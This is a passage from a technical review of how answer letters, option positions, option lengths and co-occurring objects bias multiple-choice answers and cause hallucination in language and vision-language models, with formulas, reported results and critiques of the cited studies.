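| D | 25.1% | −6.8 | +2.3 |

Letter frequency cannot fully explain these preferences. A was the rarest answer letter in training, yet LLaMA2-7B gained most when the correct answers were moved to A. The skew was also too small to matter much. C was only 1.21 times as common as A, so the difference could decide a question between them only if the other evidence was weaker than 1.21 to 1. The strongest evidence is that every letter that helped one model hurt the other, although both trained on the same questions.

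Xue and colleagues nevertheless conclude that option bias after fine-tuning depends closely on the training data. Part of their evidence comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions in which each of the five letters is correct between 19.4 and 20.4 percent of the time. They measured bias as the average size of the accuracy change over all the letters:

$$\mu_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\text{Acc}_i-\text{Acc}_0\right|$$

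$\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy on the original test, $\text{Acc}_i$ is accuracy when every correct answer is at letter $i$, and $K$ is the number of options. For LLaMA2-7B, the bias was 7.7 points on MMLU and 1.3 on CommonsenseQA. For LLaMA2-13B, it was 3.8 points on MMLU and 2.8 on CommonsenseQA.

A more even distribution of answer letters might explain the difference, but the datasets also differ in other ways. CommonsenseQA has five options per question instead of four, and about 9,000 training questions instead of 100,000. It is also much easier for these models. LLaMA2-7B answered 79.8 percent of its questions correctly, and the derivation predicts less visible bias on easier questions even if the letter preference is equally strong.

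The results within MMLU suggest that difficulty affects bias. All its subjects share one training set, but LLaMA2-13B's bias ranged from 6.2 points on science and technology, where it got 46.9 percent right, to 1.9 points on social science, where it got 68.1 percent right. The social science figure is lower than the model's bias on CommonsenseQA, even though CommonsenseQA's correct answers are spread more evenly across the letters. LLaMA2-7B was also most biased on science and technology, though its bias on the other subjects was less closely related to accuracy.

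There is better evidence that the training data affects the direction of the bias. When the correct answers were at B, LLaMA2-13B gained most after training on MMLU but lost most after training on CommonsenseQA. B was correct in 20.3 percent of the CommonsenseQA training questions, almost exactly an even share, so the reversal can't come from B being rare. But the test questions changed along with the training data, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

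### Tying a letter to its content

A model may correctly identify the object on the table as a cake and still answer "A" when the cake is option C. Xue and colleagues attribute option bias to this kind of failure in symbol binding, a model's ability to connect a letter with the content beside it. If the binding is weak, identifying the right content adds little to the evidence for the correct letter in the formula, and a letter preference can decide the answer.

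One study measured binding by giving a model each question with its options in every possible order and counting how often it chose each option's content. The score is the share of orderings in which the model chose its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In one example with 24 orderings, a model chose the four contents 8, 11, 5 and 0 times, so its score was 11/24, or 46 percent.

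The models were then trained to produce the option's content along with its letter. Bias and the binding score moved in opposite directions in eleven of the twelve comparisons across two models and six test sets. This is weaker support than it seems, because both quantities measure how much a model's answers change when the options move. The paper's appendix shows that the two are generally inversely related for a single question.

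Producing the content did not reliably reduce bias either. On MMLU, bias fell from 7.7 to 4.7 points for the 7B model but rose from 3.8 to 5.6 for the 13B model. Xue and colleagues argue that models attend more to the letter and use the content only to identify what the letter stands for. They therefore added a second term for the letter, which is larger when the model gives the correct letter a low probability.

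Their final method also uses negative examples. For each training question, it pairs a wrong option's content with a random letter and trains the model to give this answer a low probability. The loss for a negative answer $y^-$ with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t}) - \log \lambda\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question with its options, and $\lambda$ is a small threshold between 0.0001 and 0.1. The loss is zero once the average log-probability of the wrong answer's tokens falls below $\log \lambda$, so training doesn't keep pushing it down. The usual loss on the correct answer still applies.

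This method reduced the 7B model's MMLU bias from 7.7 to 2.7 points and raised its accuracy from 54.6 to 55.0 percent. For the 13B model, bias fell from 3.8 to 3.0 points and accuracy rose from 59.2 to 60.0 percent.

A simpler change worked about as well against bias. When Xue and colleagues added a copy of each training question with the options shuffled, the 7B model's bias also fell to 2.7 points, with an accuracy of 54.3 percent. They take this as evidence that the bias comes mainly from the training data. But MMLU's answer letters were already nearly balanced, and shuffling also shows the model the same correct content under different letters, which could improve binding directly. The result suggests that the arrangement of options in training questions matters even when the letter counts are nearly equal.

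Fine-tuning can also weaken an existing preference. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that Llama 2 favoured option C and Llama 3 favoured option D on US bar exam questions before fine-tuning, and that both preferences shrank with more training examples. Llama 2's choices were nearly balanced after 75 to 125 examples.

*Making Large Vision Language Models to be Good Few-shot Learners* (2024) reports a similar result for a multimodal model. Before fine-tuning, the model had a severe position bias when choosing among three candidates and a worse one among seven. After fine-tuning on instructions with five candidates, its answers were well spread across positions in both cases. A fine-tuned model's bias may therefore be an older preference that fine-tuning failed to remove, rather than one learned from the fine-tuning data.

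### Objects that appear together inside the model

In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine how uneven object frequencies in LLaVA's instruction data affect the vectors inside the model. People are far more common in the data than hairdryers, and tables appear with chairs far more often than with snowboards. They argue that training on such data makes the vectors for frequently paired objects more alike. A table then partly activates the vector for a chair, and the model may report a chair that isn't there.

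To test this, they averaged LLaVA's vectors for each type of object at different points in the network. They reduced these averages to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then looked at how close "dining table" was to the ten objects that most often appear with it in COCO:

- After CLIP, the eleven objects showed little clustering.
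- After the projector, they were close together.
- They stayed close through the lower half of the language model's 40 layers.
- Around layer 30 they moved apart, but at layer 40, just before the model chooses its next token, they were close again.

Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern for cars. They also saw one for dining tables when they used the vectors for words instead of those for image regions. They conclude that training, rather than CLIP, created the clustering, because it appears after the projector.

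The plots fit this account but leave other explanations open. Tables, chairs and cups are related in meaning, and a text model may place such words close together before it is trained on any images. The projector could be reproducing that arrangement. It also begins learning in the first stage of training, so clustering at that point can't be attributed to the instruction data alone. A stronger test would compare related objects that rarely appear together with equally related objects that often do.

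Their remedy comes from causal inference. Let $X$ be an object in the image, $Y$ the model's words and $z$ another object that may appear with it. Ordinary training learns

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z \mid X)$$

If $X$ is a table, $P(z \mid X)$ is much larger for chairs than for toasters, so the model learns about tables mostly from scenes with chairs. The proposed correction weights each accompanying object by its overall frequency instead:

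$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

The notation $do(X)$ means setting $X$ from outside, which breaks its usual link with $z$. Computing this sum for every answer would be too expensive, so Hu and colleagues approximate it with an extra module. They first train an ordinary model for a tenth of a pass through the data and use it to compute an average vector for each type of object. These vectors form a matrix $D$. The modified projector then gives

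$$\text{Projector}(f) + \text{softmax}\left(\frac{f\,(DW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{\sigma}}\right)(DW_v)\,W_o$$

where $f$ is an image vector from CLIP, $\sigma$ is the vector size, and the $W$ matrices are learned. The second term mixes the average object vectors and adds the result to the projector's usual output. A similar module in the last layer of the language model uses average vectors for both image regions and words.

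In the correction that Hu and colleagues derived, the weights $P(z)$ do not depend on the image, but in the module the mixture depends on $f$. They chose this because fixed weights would add the same vector every time. This makes the module more flexible, but a gain in performance is no longer clear evidence for the causal argument.

The experiments compared models trained with and without the modules on several tests. POPE, by Li, Du and colleagues, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. Its random version chooses absent objects at random, while its adversarial version chooses ones that often appear with the objects in the image. CHAIR measures the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image, so a lower score is better.

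| Model | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | CHAIR | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 71.7 → 72.7 | 67.2 → 67.5 | 33.0 → 30.9 | 714 → 757 |
| LLaVA 13B | 78.6 → 79.5 | 70.1 → 70.8 | 30.3 → 28.2 | 711 → 872 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 87.3 → 88.2 | 84.2 → 84.6 | 52.1 → 51.4 | 1509 → 1522 |

The original 13B model gained the most, 22.6 percent on MME, while LLaVA-1.5 gained 0.9 percent. The models with the modules also did slightly better on most general benchmarks.

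The POPE results are hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. If the modules work by separating objects that often appear together, they should help most on the adversarial version, but all three models improved less on it than on the random version.

Hu and colleagues also tested the modules separately on the original 7B model. CHAIR fell from 33.0 to 32.7 with only the language-model module, to 31.9 with only the projector module and to 30.9 with both. Some arrangements of the learned matrices sharply increased hallucination. Small gains could come from the parameters the modules add or, for the original LLaVA, from the different batch size and learning rate used in the first training stage.

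In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) covered one object in each of 500 COCO training pictures with a black rectangle. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 95.4 percent of the objects in the original pictures, but correctly answered "no" for only 49.0 percent of the covered ones. It did better on pictures from COCO's validation set, which suggests that training on particular pictures made this error more likely.

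To find where LLaVA-1.5's errors arise, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect dogs from the model's internal vectors, then tested them on 177 pictures in which the dog was covered. Even in the last layer, the classifiers were right about 95 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the model's own answers. They conclude that the vectors contain the needed information and that the errors come mainly from the output head, the final matrix that turns the model's last vector into logits. They also found that when a picture contained a remote control, the model gave higher logits to absent objects such as a television or laptop than to other absent objects.

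This does not rule out a fault earlier in the network. The classifiers averaged the vectors of many tokens and had been trained to find dogs, while the output head receives only the last token's vector. Because every test picture had its dog covered, a classifier that predicted "no dog" too often would also score well. Both papers report signs that frequent pairings of objects influence the model, but they disagree on where this happens, and neither retrained a model on data with different object pairs.

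### Retraining on skewed data

The most direct test would change one regularity in the instruction data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The closest experiment on images is by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*. They used GPT-4 to write 400,000 instructions. Positive ones fit the picture, while negative ones mention an absent object, a wrong attribute or a wrong fact. They trained models on five mixtures of the two kinds and asked them to answer "yes" or "no":

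| Training instructions | Accuracy on positive instructions | Accuracy on negative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Close to 100% | Below 10% |
| Two positive for each negative | 95% | 50–59% |
| Equal numbers | 92% | 80–89% |
| Two negative for each positive | 87% | 80–89% |
| All negative | 10% | Above 90% |

These results fit the frequency term well at the extremes. If "no" is never correct in training, the formula gives it a probability of zero, however clear the picture is. Between the extremes, the effect depends on which type of instruction is in the majority. Compared with equal numbers, having twice as many positive instructions as negative ones lowered scores on the negative ones by at least 20 points, while the reverse ratio lowered scores on the positive ones by only 5 points. An existing tendency to say "yes" could explain this difference, as could negative instructions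 being harder.

Negative instructions make "no" more frequent in the training data, but they also teach a model what a mismatch between text and picture looks like. A model trained on fewer of them may therefore be worse at noticing a mismatch. Liu and colleagues show that the balance of instructions strongly affects behaviour, but they do not show that answer frequency alone is responsible.

*HalluciDoctor* (2023) also retrained a multimodal model, MiniGPT-4, and changed only its instruction data, but to remove hallucinated content rather than add a chosen skew. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* found that fine-tuning on synthetic examples made models rely less on spurious correlations that the examples did not include, though it somewhat reduced overall performance. Changing the data can reduce reliance on shortcuts, but this doesn't show that the original instruction data caused that reliance.

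For letters, the nearest experiment is in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, where training text-only models on two-option questions made them choose "A" and "B" too often. Before training, the models' preference for these letters was weaker than after training on two options but stronger than after training on ten, so training shifted it in both directions. However, the method was reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of minimising the loss on a given target.

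*RaVL* (2024) deliberately created correlations in image data. In one training set, handwritten nines usually appeared with a red rectangle. In another, people usually appeared with couches. The test sets had neither correlation. But the models were of the same type as CLIP, which doesn't generate answers to instructions.

No published experiment appears to have skewed the correct letters or object pairs in a visual instruction dataset and retrained a LLaVA-style model on each version. For letters, researchers could do this without much difficulty by reordering the options in the A-OKVQA part of LLaVA-1.5's mixture so that "A" is correct 40 percent of the time in one version, "D" 40 percent of the time in another, and all four letters equally often in a third. The pictures, questions and answer contents would stay the same. If models learn letter preferences from these frequencies, their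 preferences should shift towards "A" in the first version and "D" in the second, mostly on hard questions. If all three models prefer the same letter equally strongly, the preference must come from something other than the letter frequencies.

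## Preference for certain answer positions and letters

Researchers can measure which options a trained model prefers without retraining it, and several groups have done so. They use different measures, and a model can look stable on one and unstable on another.

### Accuracy at each position

Suppose a researcher rearranges a test so that the correct answer to every question is A, measures a model's accuracy, and then does the same for B, C and D. The (invented) results are 60, 48, 45 and 39 percent. On the original test, which has correct answers under all four letters, the model scored 48 percent. Three measures summarise the differences:

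| Measure | Calculation | Result | Value without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best ratio | 39 / 60 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | √((12² + 0² + 3² + 9²) / 4) | 7.6 points | 0 |
| Mean shift from the original score | (12 + 0 + 3 + 9) / 4 | 6 points | 0 |

Xue and colleagues used the mean shift for text-only models. It depends on where the original test places its correct answers as well as on the model. If more of them were under A, the same model might score 52 percent on that test, and the mean shift would rise to 8 points. The ratio depends on overall accuracy. A ten-point gap gives a ratio of 0.89 when the accuracies are 90 and 80 percent, but 0.67 when they are 30 and 20 percent.

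A simpler check is to count how often a model chooses each letter and compare this with how often the letter is correct.

All these measures average over many questions, so they can miss instability on individual ones. For example, on a two-question test, a model might get the first question right only when the correct option is A or B, and the second only when it is C or D. Its accuracy would be 50 percent at every position, so all three measures would show no bias, even though both of its answers depend on the order of the options.

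### Accuracy under every ordering

Robust accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every ordering of the options:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{\pi \in \Pi_i} a_{i\pi}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $\Pi_i$ is the set of orderings of question $i$'s options, and $a_{i\pi}$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under ordering $\pi$ and 0 otherwise. A question with four options has 24 orderings, and a wrong answer under any one of them makes the product zero.

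Zong and colleagues applied this kind of test to multimodal models in 2023, in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*. They searched for orderings that made a model fail, and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly under every ordering they tried. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones in the same family.

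Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B using V*, a set of 191 questions about images, 107 with four options and 84 with two. In one condition, the model chose among letters. In the others, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each option, with or without letters in the prompt.

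| Letters in the prompt | Model chooses by | Original order | Average over orderings | Right under every ordering | Same choice under every ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Letter | 41.4% | 40.3% | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| Yes | Option text | 47.6% | 44.7% | 23.0% | 46.1% |
| No | Option text | 50.3% | 46.6% | 28.3% | 61.3% |

With letters, LLaVA's choice changed at least once on 83 percent of the questions. Random guessing would score about 36 percent on this mix, so the model could not reliably answer many of the questions, and even a weak preference could determine its choice.

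The first two rows use the same prompts and differ only in how Cheng and colleagues read off the answer. This change raised the share of stable choices from 17 to 46 percent, and removing the letters added another 15 points. Much of the instability therefore seems to arise when the model turns a preferred option into a letter, which fits the weak binding between letters and contents that Xue and colleagues described. But 39 percent of choices still changed without letters, so the order of the contents matters too.

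A model can even change its answer when the correct option stays where it is. On a V* question about which cartoon character is on a clock, LLaVA correctly chose Mickey Mouse, but it chose Bugs Bunny after Cheng and colleagues rearranged only the three wrong options. They point out that moving the correct answer can't explain this change. A preference for certain positions still could, if a tempting wrong option had moved into a favoured one.

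Four options can be ordered in 24 ways. Instead of testing them all, MMBench uses circular evaluation, which tests only four. It moves the first option to the end and the others up one place, so vase, laptop, cake, cat becomes laptop, cake, cat, vase. It repeats this until every option has been in every position, and the model must answer correctly each time. A model can pass all four orderings and still fail some of the other 20. In particular, circular evaluation never rearranges the wrong options while leaving the correct one in place, which was the change that produced the Bugs Bunny result.

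Robust accuracy also becomes stricter as the number of options grows. A model with an independent 98 percent chance of being right on each attempt would have a robust accuracy of 96 percent with two options, 89 percent with three and 62 percent with four. Scores for different numbers of options are therefore not directly comparable.

### The first option in LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, used both kinds of measure on nine open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to choose left, right, front or behind to describe where one object was in relation to another. Three of the six image sets show computer-generated scenes, such as a sphere next to a cube, and three come from public benchmarks. They asked each question with the answer options in every possible order, so the correct answer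 appeared equally often at each position.

| Family | Models | Worst-to-best ratio | Position with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 3 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Always the first |
| InternVL | 2 | At least 0.85 with two options, as low as 0.56 with more | The first, with three or four options |
| Qwen | 4 | At least 0.85 | First or second |

Ma and colleagues averaged the accuracies within each family before computing these ratios, so opposite preferences in two Qwen models could cancel out. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of model family from that of size, since both InternVL models have only about a billion parameters.

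Their robust accuracies for the individual LLaVA models, averaged over the three computer-generated sets, are low even though the pictures contain just two objects:

| Model | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.2% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, built on Vicuna-7B | 79.7% | 60.5% | 40.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, built on Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 22.8% | 0.9% |

The scores fall from left to right partly because of the stricter scoring. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25 percent with two options and about 0.1 percent with three. The scores also fall because these models tend to choose certain added words, such as "behind", wherever they appear in the list. Order is therefore only one reason why LLaVA-1.5 reliably answers just 0.9 percent of these questions with four options.

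The first two models in the table both combine Vicuna-7B with CLIP, but with four options LLaVA-1.6 has a robust accuracy of 40.9 percent and the other model has 0.9 percent. The base language model and vision encoder alone can't explain that gap. LLaVA-1.6 was trained on different data and also processes images at a higher resolution, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made it more reliable.

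In all these tests the first option was labelled "A". The LLaVA models may therefore prefer the letter, the place or both.

### Reversing the labels

Atabuzzaman and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing the usual labels with reversed ones, which run from D to A.

Reversal cannot distinguish a preference for the two ends of the list from a preference for the letters "A" and "D", because "A" and "D" remain at the ends and "B" and "C" remain in the middle.

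The test contains 63,894 questions about 10,649 types of birds, dogs, other species, aircraft, cars and food. Each question asks which of four descriptions fits a photograph. Its difficulty depends on how similar the wrong descriptions are to the right one, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. An easy bird question might include descriptions of vehicles and food, a medium one describes other birds, and a hard one describes birds that look very similar. Half the questions name the species or model in the options, and half only describe it.

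Correct answers are spread almost evenly across the answer letters in the large sets. Among the hard questions about species from iNaturalist, which supplies 94 percent of the benchmark, each letter is correct between 24.6 and 25.4 percent of the time. Some small sets are less even, such as the easy aircraft questions, where "D" is correct for only 11 of 70.

LLaVA-1.5-13B's preference for "A" was so strong on the hard bird questions without names that the letter made up about three quarters of its answers with either labelling. Even so, its accuracy hardly changed when the labels ran backwards. The table gives accuracy with the usual labels, followed by accuracy with reversed ones:

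| Questions | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dogs, without names | 99.8 → 93.5 | 100 → 70.3 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Medium aircraft, with names | 48.9 → 42.3 | 98.0 → 43.1 | 99.7 → 100 | 95.7 → 95.4 |
| Hard birds, without names | 37.5 → 34.7 | 61.8 → 46.4 | 64.9 → 63.3 | 62.2 → 61.0 |

In Atabuzzaman and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was more sensitive to reversal than LLaVA, although they single out LLaVA as the most sensitive model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost accuracy in all 36 combinations of dataset, difficulty and naming, and lost the most, 55 points, on medium-difficulty aircraft questions. LLaVA lost at most 30 points, and its accuracy rose on several hard sets. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model never lost more than about five points.

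A fall in accuracy is also a poor measure of letter bias. A model that always answered "A" would score about 25 percent with either labelling, so its accuracy would barely change when the labels were reversed, despite its bias. LLaVA comes close to this on the hard bird questions.

Conversely, a model can lose accuracy without preferring any option. It may identify the third description as correct and answer "C", the usual label for the third option, even though that option is now labelled "B". This could explain why Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 30 points on easy dog questions, all of which it had answered correctly with the usual labels. Lists that run from D to A are rare, so reversing the labels partly tests whether a model can handle an unfamiliar format. Counts of the chosen letters are better evidence of a preference, and LLaVA's counts clearly show one for "A".

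### Numerals, small letters and different language models

When Atabuzzaman and colleagues replaced the answer letters with the numerals 1 to 4 on hard bird and car questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B preferred "1" regardless of its position among the options, as it had with "A". This suggests that the preference for "A" doesn't come only from how often that letter was correct in LLaVA's instruction data.

LLaVA-1.5's instructions for multiple-choice questions ask for letters, so their letter counts could not have directly taught the model to prefer "1". It may have learned to favour the first symbol of any series, or had this preference before instruction tuning. Its accuracy also fell close to chance with numerals. With the labels in their usual order, it scored 25 to 27 percent on the four sets, compared with 28 to 40 percent with letters. A model that had seen only lettered options in training might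 well have trouble connecting numerals with descriptions, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Changing the symbols can also weaken a preference. Zeno, Jedidi and Gomez (2025), in *Choosing 'Right' from Wrong*, tested models on photographs from the What's Up benchmark, in which an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of another. They asked each question in all 24 orderings, so an unbiased model would choose each letter about a quarter of the time. Here are the results for six of the models with capital letters:

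| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, Mistral-7B | 45% | 24% | 18% | 13% | 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6, Vicuna-7B | 21% | 24% | 34% | 21% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.6, Vicuna-13B | 5% | 32% | 33% | 29% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.6, Llama3-8B | 9% | 35% | 33% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52% | 37% | 6% | 5% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 29% | 33% | 21% | 57% |

With lowercase labels, Qwen2-VL-7B chose "a" only 31 percent of the time, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 54 percent. The options and their order were the same, so the difference must come from the labels. The results for most of the LLaVA models changed much less.

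A model can be accurate overall and still strongly prefer some answer letters over others. The Llama3 version of LLaVA-1.6 had the highest accuracy in the study, at 76 percent, but it chose "A" for only 9 percent of questions, although "A" was correct for 25 percent. It therefore answered at most 36 percent of the "A" questions correctly, and it must have averaged about 89 percent on the rest. Its worst-to-best ratio is at most 0.40.

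The four LLaVA-1.6 versions differ in their base language models and in the letters they favour, so the language model is a plausible source of the preference. Ma and colleagues found that the LLaVA family as a whole favours the first option, but not all four versions do. The Mistral version's strong preference for "A" may have dominated the family average.

The prompts could also be responsible. Zeno and colleagues used whole captions as options and ended each prompt with the start of an answer, up to an opening bracket, while Ma and colleagues used direction words as options. Such differences can greatly affect a model's results. For example, in Ma and colleagues' test, Qwen2-VL-7B found the three-option questions about another set of What's Up pictures much easier. It answered 97.5 percent of them correctly under all six orderings, so any letter preference could have affected few of its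 answers. A model's preferred letter is therefore not fixed, and a measurement from one test may not apply to another.

### Longer options

Options differ in length as well as in place and label. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, took hard questions from the benchmark described above and had GPT-4o rewrite the options in four ways:

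- All four options are long.
- All four are short, at about half that length.
- The correct option is short and the wrong ones are long.
- The correct option is long and the wrong ones are short.

The correct answer to each question has the same letter and place in all four versions, so a preference for either can't explain differences between them. These are the accuracies on bird questions without species names:

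| Model | All long | All short | Only the correct option short | Only the correct option long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.7% | 31.2% | 8.9% | 96.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.3% | 42.6% | 15.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9% | 61.0% | 26.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.3% | 63.2% | 47.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

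LLaVA-1.5-7B barely beats chance when the options are equally long. It gets nearly everything right when the correct option is the longest and does far worse than chance when the correct option is the shortest. On these questions, its answers depend much more on the length of the options than on the photograph.

Larger models are not consistently less affected. The gap between the last two columns is 43 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 56 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a gap of 26 points. When the correct answer was short, its accuracy was the same whether the wrong options were short or long, which suggests that it was not biased toward long wrong options.

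Part of the gap may come from useful information rather than bias, since a longer correct option mentions more features of the bird that a model can check against the photograph. In a follow-up test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.0 percent when the options were only species names. Adding descriptions to the wrong options lowered this to 53.3 percent, while adding one to the correct option raised it to 93.2 percent. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas attribute the whole 40-point difference to length, but the descriptions also contain information about the species' appearance. Adding descriptions to the wrong options didn't lower InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy.

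The more convincing evidence comes from blurred photographs, which make the extra details harder to check. With options of equal length, blurring reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on birds from 64.9 to 35.7 percent. When only the correct option was long, the model still scored 83.7 percent. The accuracy gap between long and short correct answers widened from 67 to 72 percentage points. For InternVL2.5-8B, the gap widened only from 50 to 52 points, although that model's accuracy with equal lengths also fell by about half. Both models still relied heavily on length when the photographs were blurred, but blurring clearly increased this reliance only in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

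Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas looked for where the preference arises by applying Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output head to its internal vectors at every layer, using 200 questions with short correct answers. From layer 14 onwards, the longest wrong option was on average more probable than the correct one. They conclude that the early layers contain enough visual evidence and that later layers override it. But the early layers gave every option a probability close to 25 percent, which may mean that the answer had not yet been computed at that depth.

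### More recent models

The most recent broad test is the one with six orderings by Paruchuri and colleagues, who ran 18 models in May 2026, including six closed ones. On their three multiple-choice datasets, the averages for the closed models were:

| Model | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17% |
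| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23% |

Among the open models, Qwen3.5-VL 27B had the lowest rate, at 27 percent, while the smallest Qwen3.5-VL, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached 79 percent. More capable models were generally more stable, but none was completely stable. Testing all possible orderings instead of a sample of six could raise these rates but not lower them.

In a smaller test with at most 100 questions per dataset, Gemini-Pro changed its answer on 29 percent of questions from MathVision, 10 percent from MMLU-Pro and 6 percent from CommonsenseQA. MathVision is the only one of the three with images. The images may make the model less stable, or MathVision's mathematics questions may just be harder.

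Some answers would have changed even without reordering, because closed models can answer the same prompt differently even with settings that should make them deterministic. Paruchuri and colleagues measured this for the two Gemini models by repeating questions with the order unchanged. On MMLU-Pro, reordering accounted for roughly 51 to 75 percent of the instability. They don't report a verified figure for MathVision, so it is unclear how much of the 29 percent comes from reordering.

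A changed answer also doesn't show that a model prefers a particular letter or position. The study therefore shows that models from 2026 are sensitive to order, but not that they share LLaVA-1.5's preference for "A". There seems to be no comparable published test with images for the newer models the companies have since released.

Work on text-only models suggests that larger size and more reasoning both reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models have less position bias on MMLU, and that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" reduces it in almost all the models tested. Paruchuri and colleagues found that when passages of evidence were reordered, Gemini-Pro changed its answers to hard medical questions less often if it could reason for longer. On easier MMLU-Pro questions, more reasoning made almost no difference to how often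 reordering the options changed its answer.

### Effects on benchmark scores

An uneven answer key can change a model's score even if its abilities stay the same. For example, a hypothetical model might have accuracies of 60, 48, 45 and 39 percent when the correct answer is "A", "B", "C" and "D", respectively, while a second model has the same accuracies in reverse order. If each letter is correct equally often, both models score 48 percent. If "A" is correct for 40 percent of the questions, "B" for 30, "C" for 20 and "D" for 10, the first model scores 51.3 percent and the second 44.7. Reversing these proportions would put the second model ahead by the same margin.

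Spreading the correct answers evenly across the letters makes the comparison between models fair, but each model still gets some questions wrong because it favours certain letters. A model may have weak evidence for the correct option and still choose a favoured letter, so its score understates what it could extract from the image. Correcting the logits or taking a vote over several orderings of the options can therefore raise accuracy without retraining.

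Changing the answer format can shift a benchmark score as much as improving the model. On V*, with the options in their original order, Cheng and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 41.4 to 50.3 percent without changing its weights, by removing the option letters and comparing the probabilities of the option texts. If one research group used letters and another compared option texts, they could mistake this nine-point difference for progress.

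The accuracy of stronger models varies less with ordering, but still enough to change a ranking. Paruchuri and colleagues compared Gemini results over 26 combinations of model, dataset and type of reordering, where the reordered items were documents, images or answer options. Average accuracy was 62.9 percent with a single ordering, 58.0 percent with the least favourable orderings and 67.4 percent with the most favourable.

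*Addressing Blind Guessing* reports the same problem in video benchmarks and attributes models' preferences to positional patterns in their training data. Yang, Liu and Wei make a similar claim about instruction data, but skewed scores from trained models can't confirm that these patterns cause the preferences.

Reporting both average accuracy over all orderings and robust accuracy would let readers distinguish a model that answers 40 percent of the questions correctly in every ordering from one that answers each question correctly in 40 percent of orderings. Developers rarely report this. Paruchuri and colleagues found no model card (the document that describes a released model) that reported how often answers change with order.

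## Reliance on accompanying objects, backgrounds and question wording

To detect a shortcut that depends on the picture, such as saying there is a table because the picture shows people, a researcher has to compare the model's answers on pictures that contain the cue with its answers on pictures that don't. Reordering the answer options can't reveal this kind of shortcut. To detect a shortcut that depends on the question's wording, the researcher keeps the question the same and changes or removes the picture.

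Nearly all of these tests examine finished models, so they can show that a model relies on a cue but not whether instruction tuning caused that reliance.

### Missed objects and false reports

Fire hydrants usually stand in streets. A model that uses the street as a cue may miss a hydrant in a warehouse, and it may report one in a street that has none. Hosseini and colleagues measure each error as a difference between two probabilities:

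$$\text{recognition gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue})$$

$$\text{hallucination gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, no cue})$$

If the cue makes no difference to the model's answers, both gaps are zero.

Llama-3.2 recognised 96 percent of hydrants in street scenes but 83 percent in unusual settings, a recognition gap of 13 percentage points. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in other pictures. The hallucination gap, the difference between two such rates, was 10.2 percentage points. If the ratio and the gap describe the same pictures, the model wrongly reported a hydrant in about 12 percent of the street scenes and 2 percent of the others.

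### Finding the cues automatically

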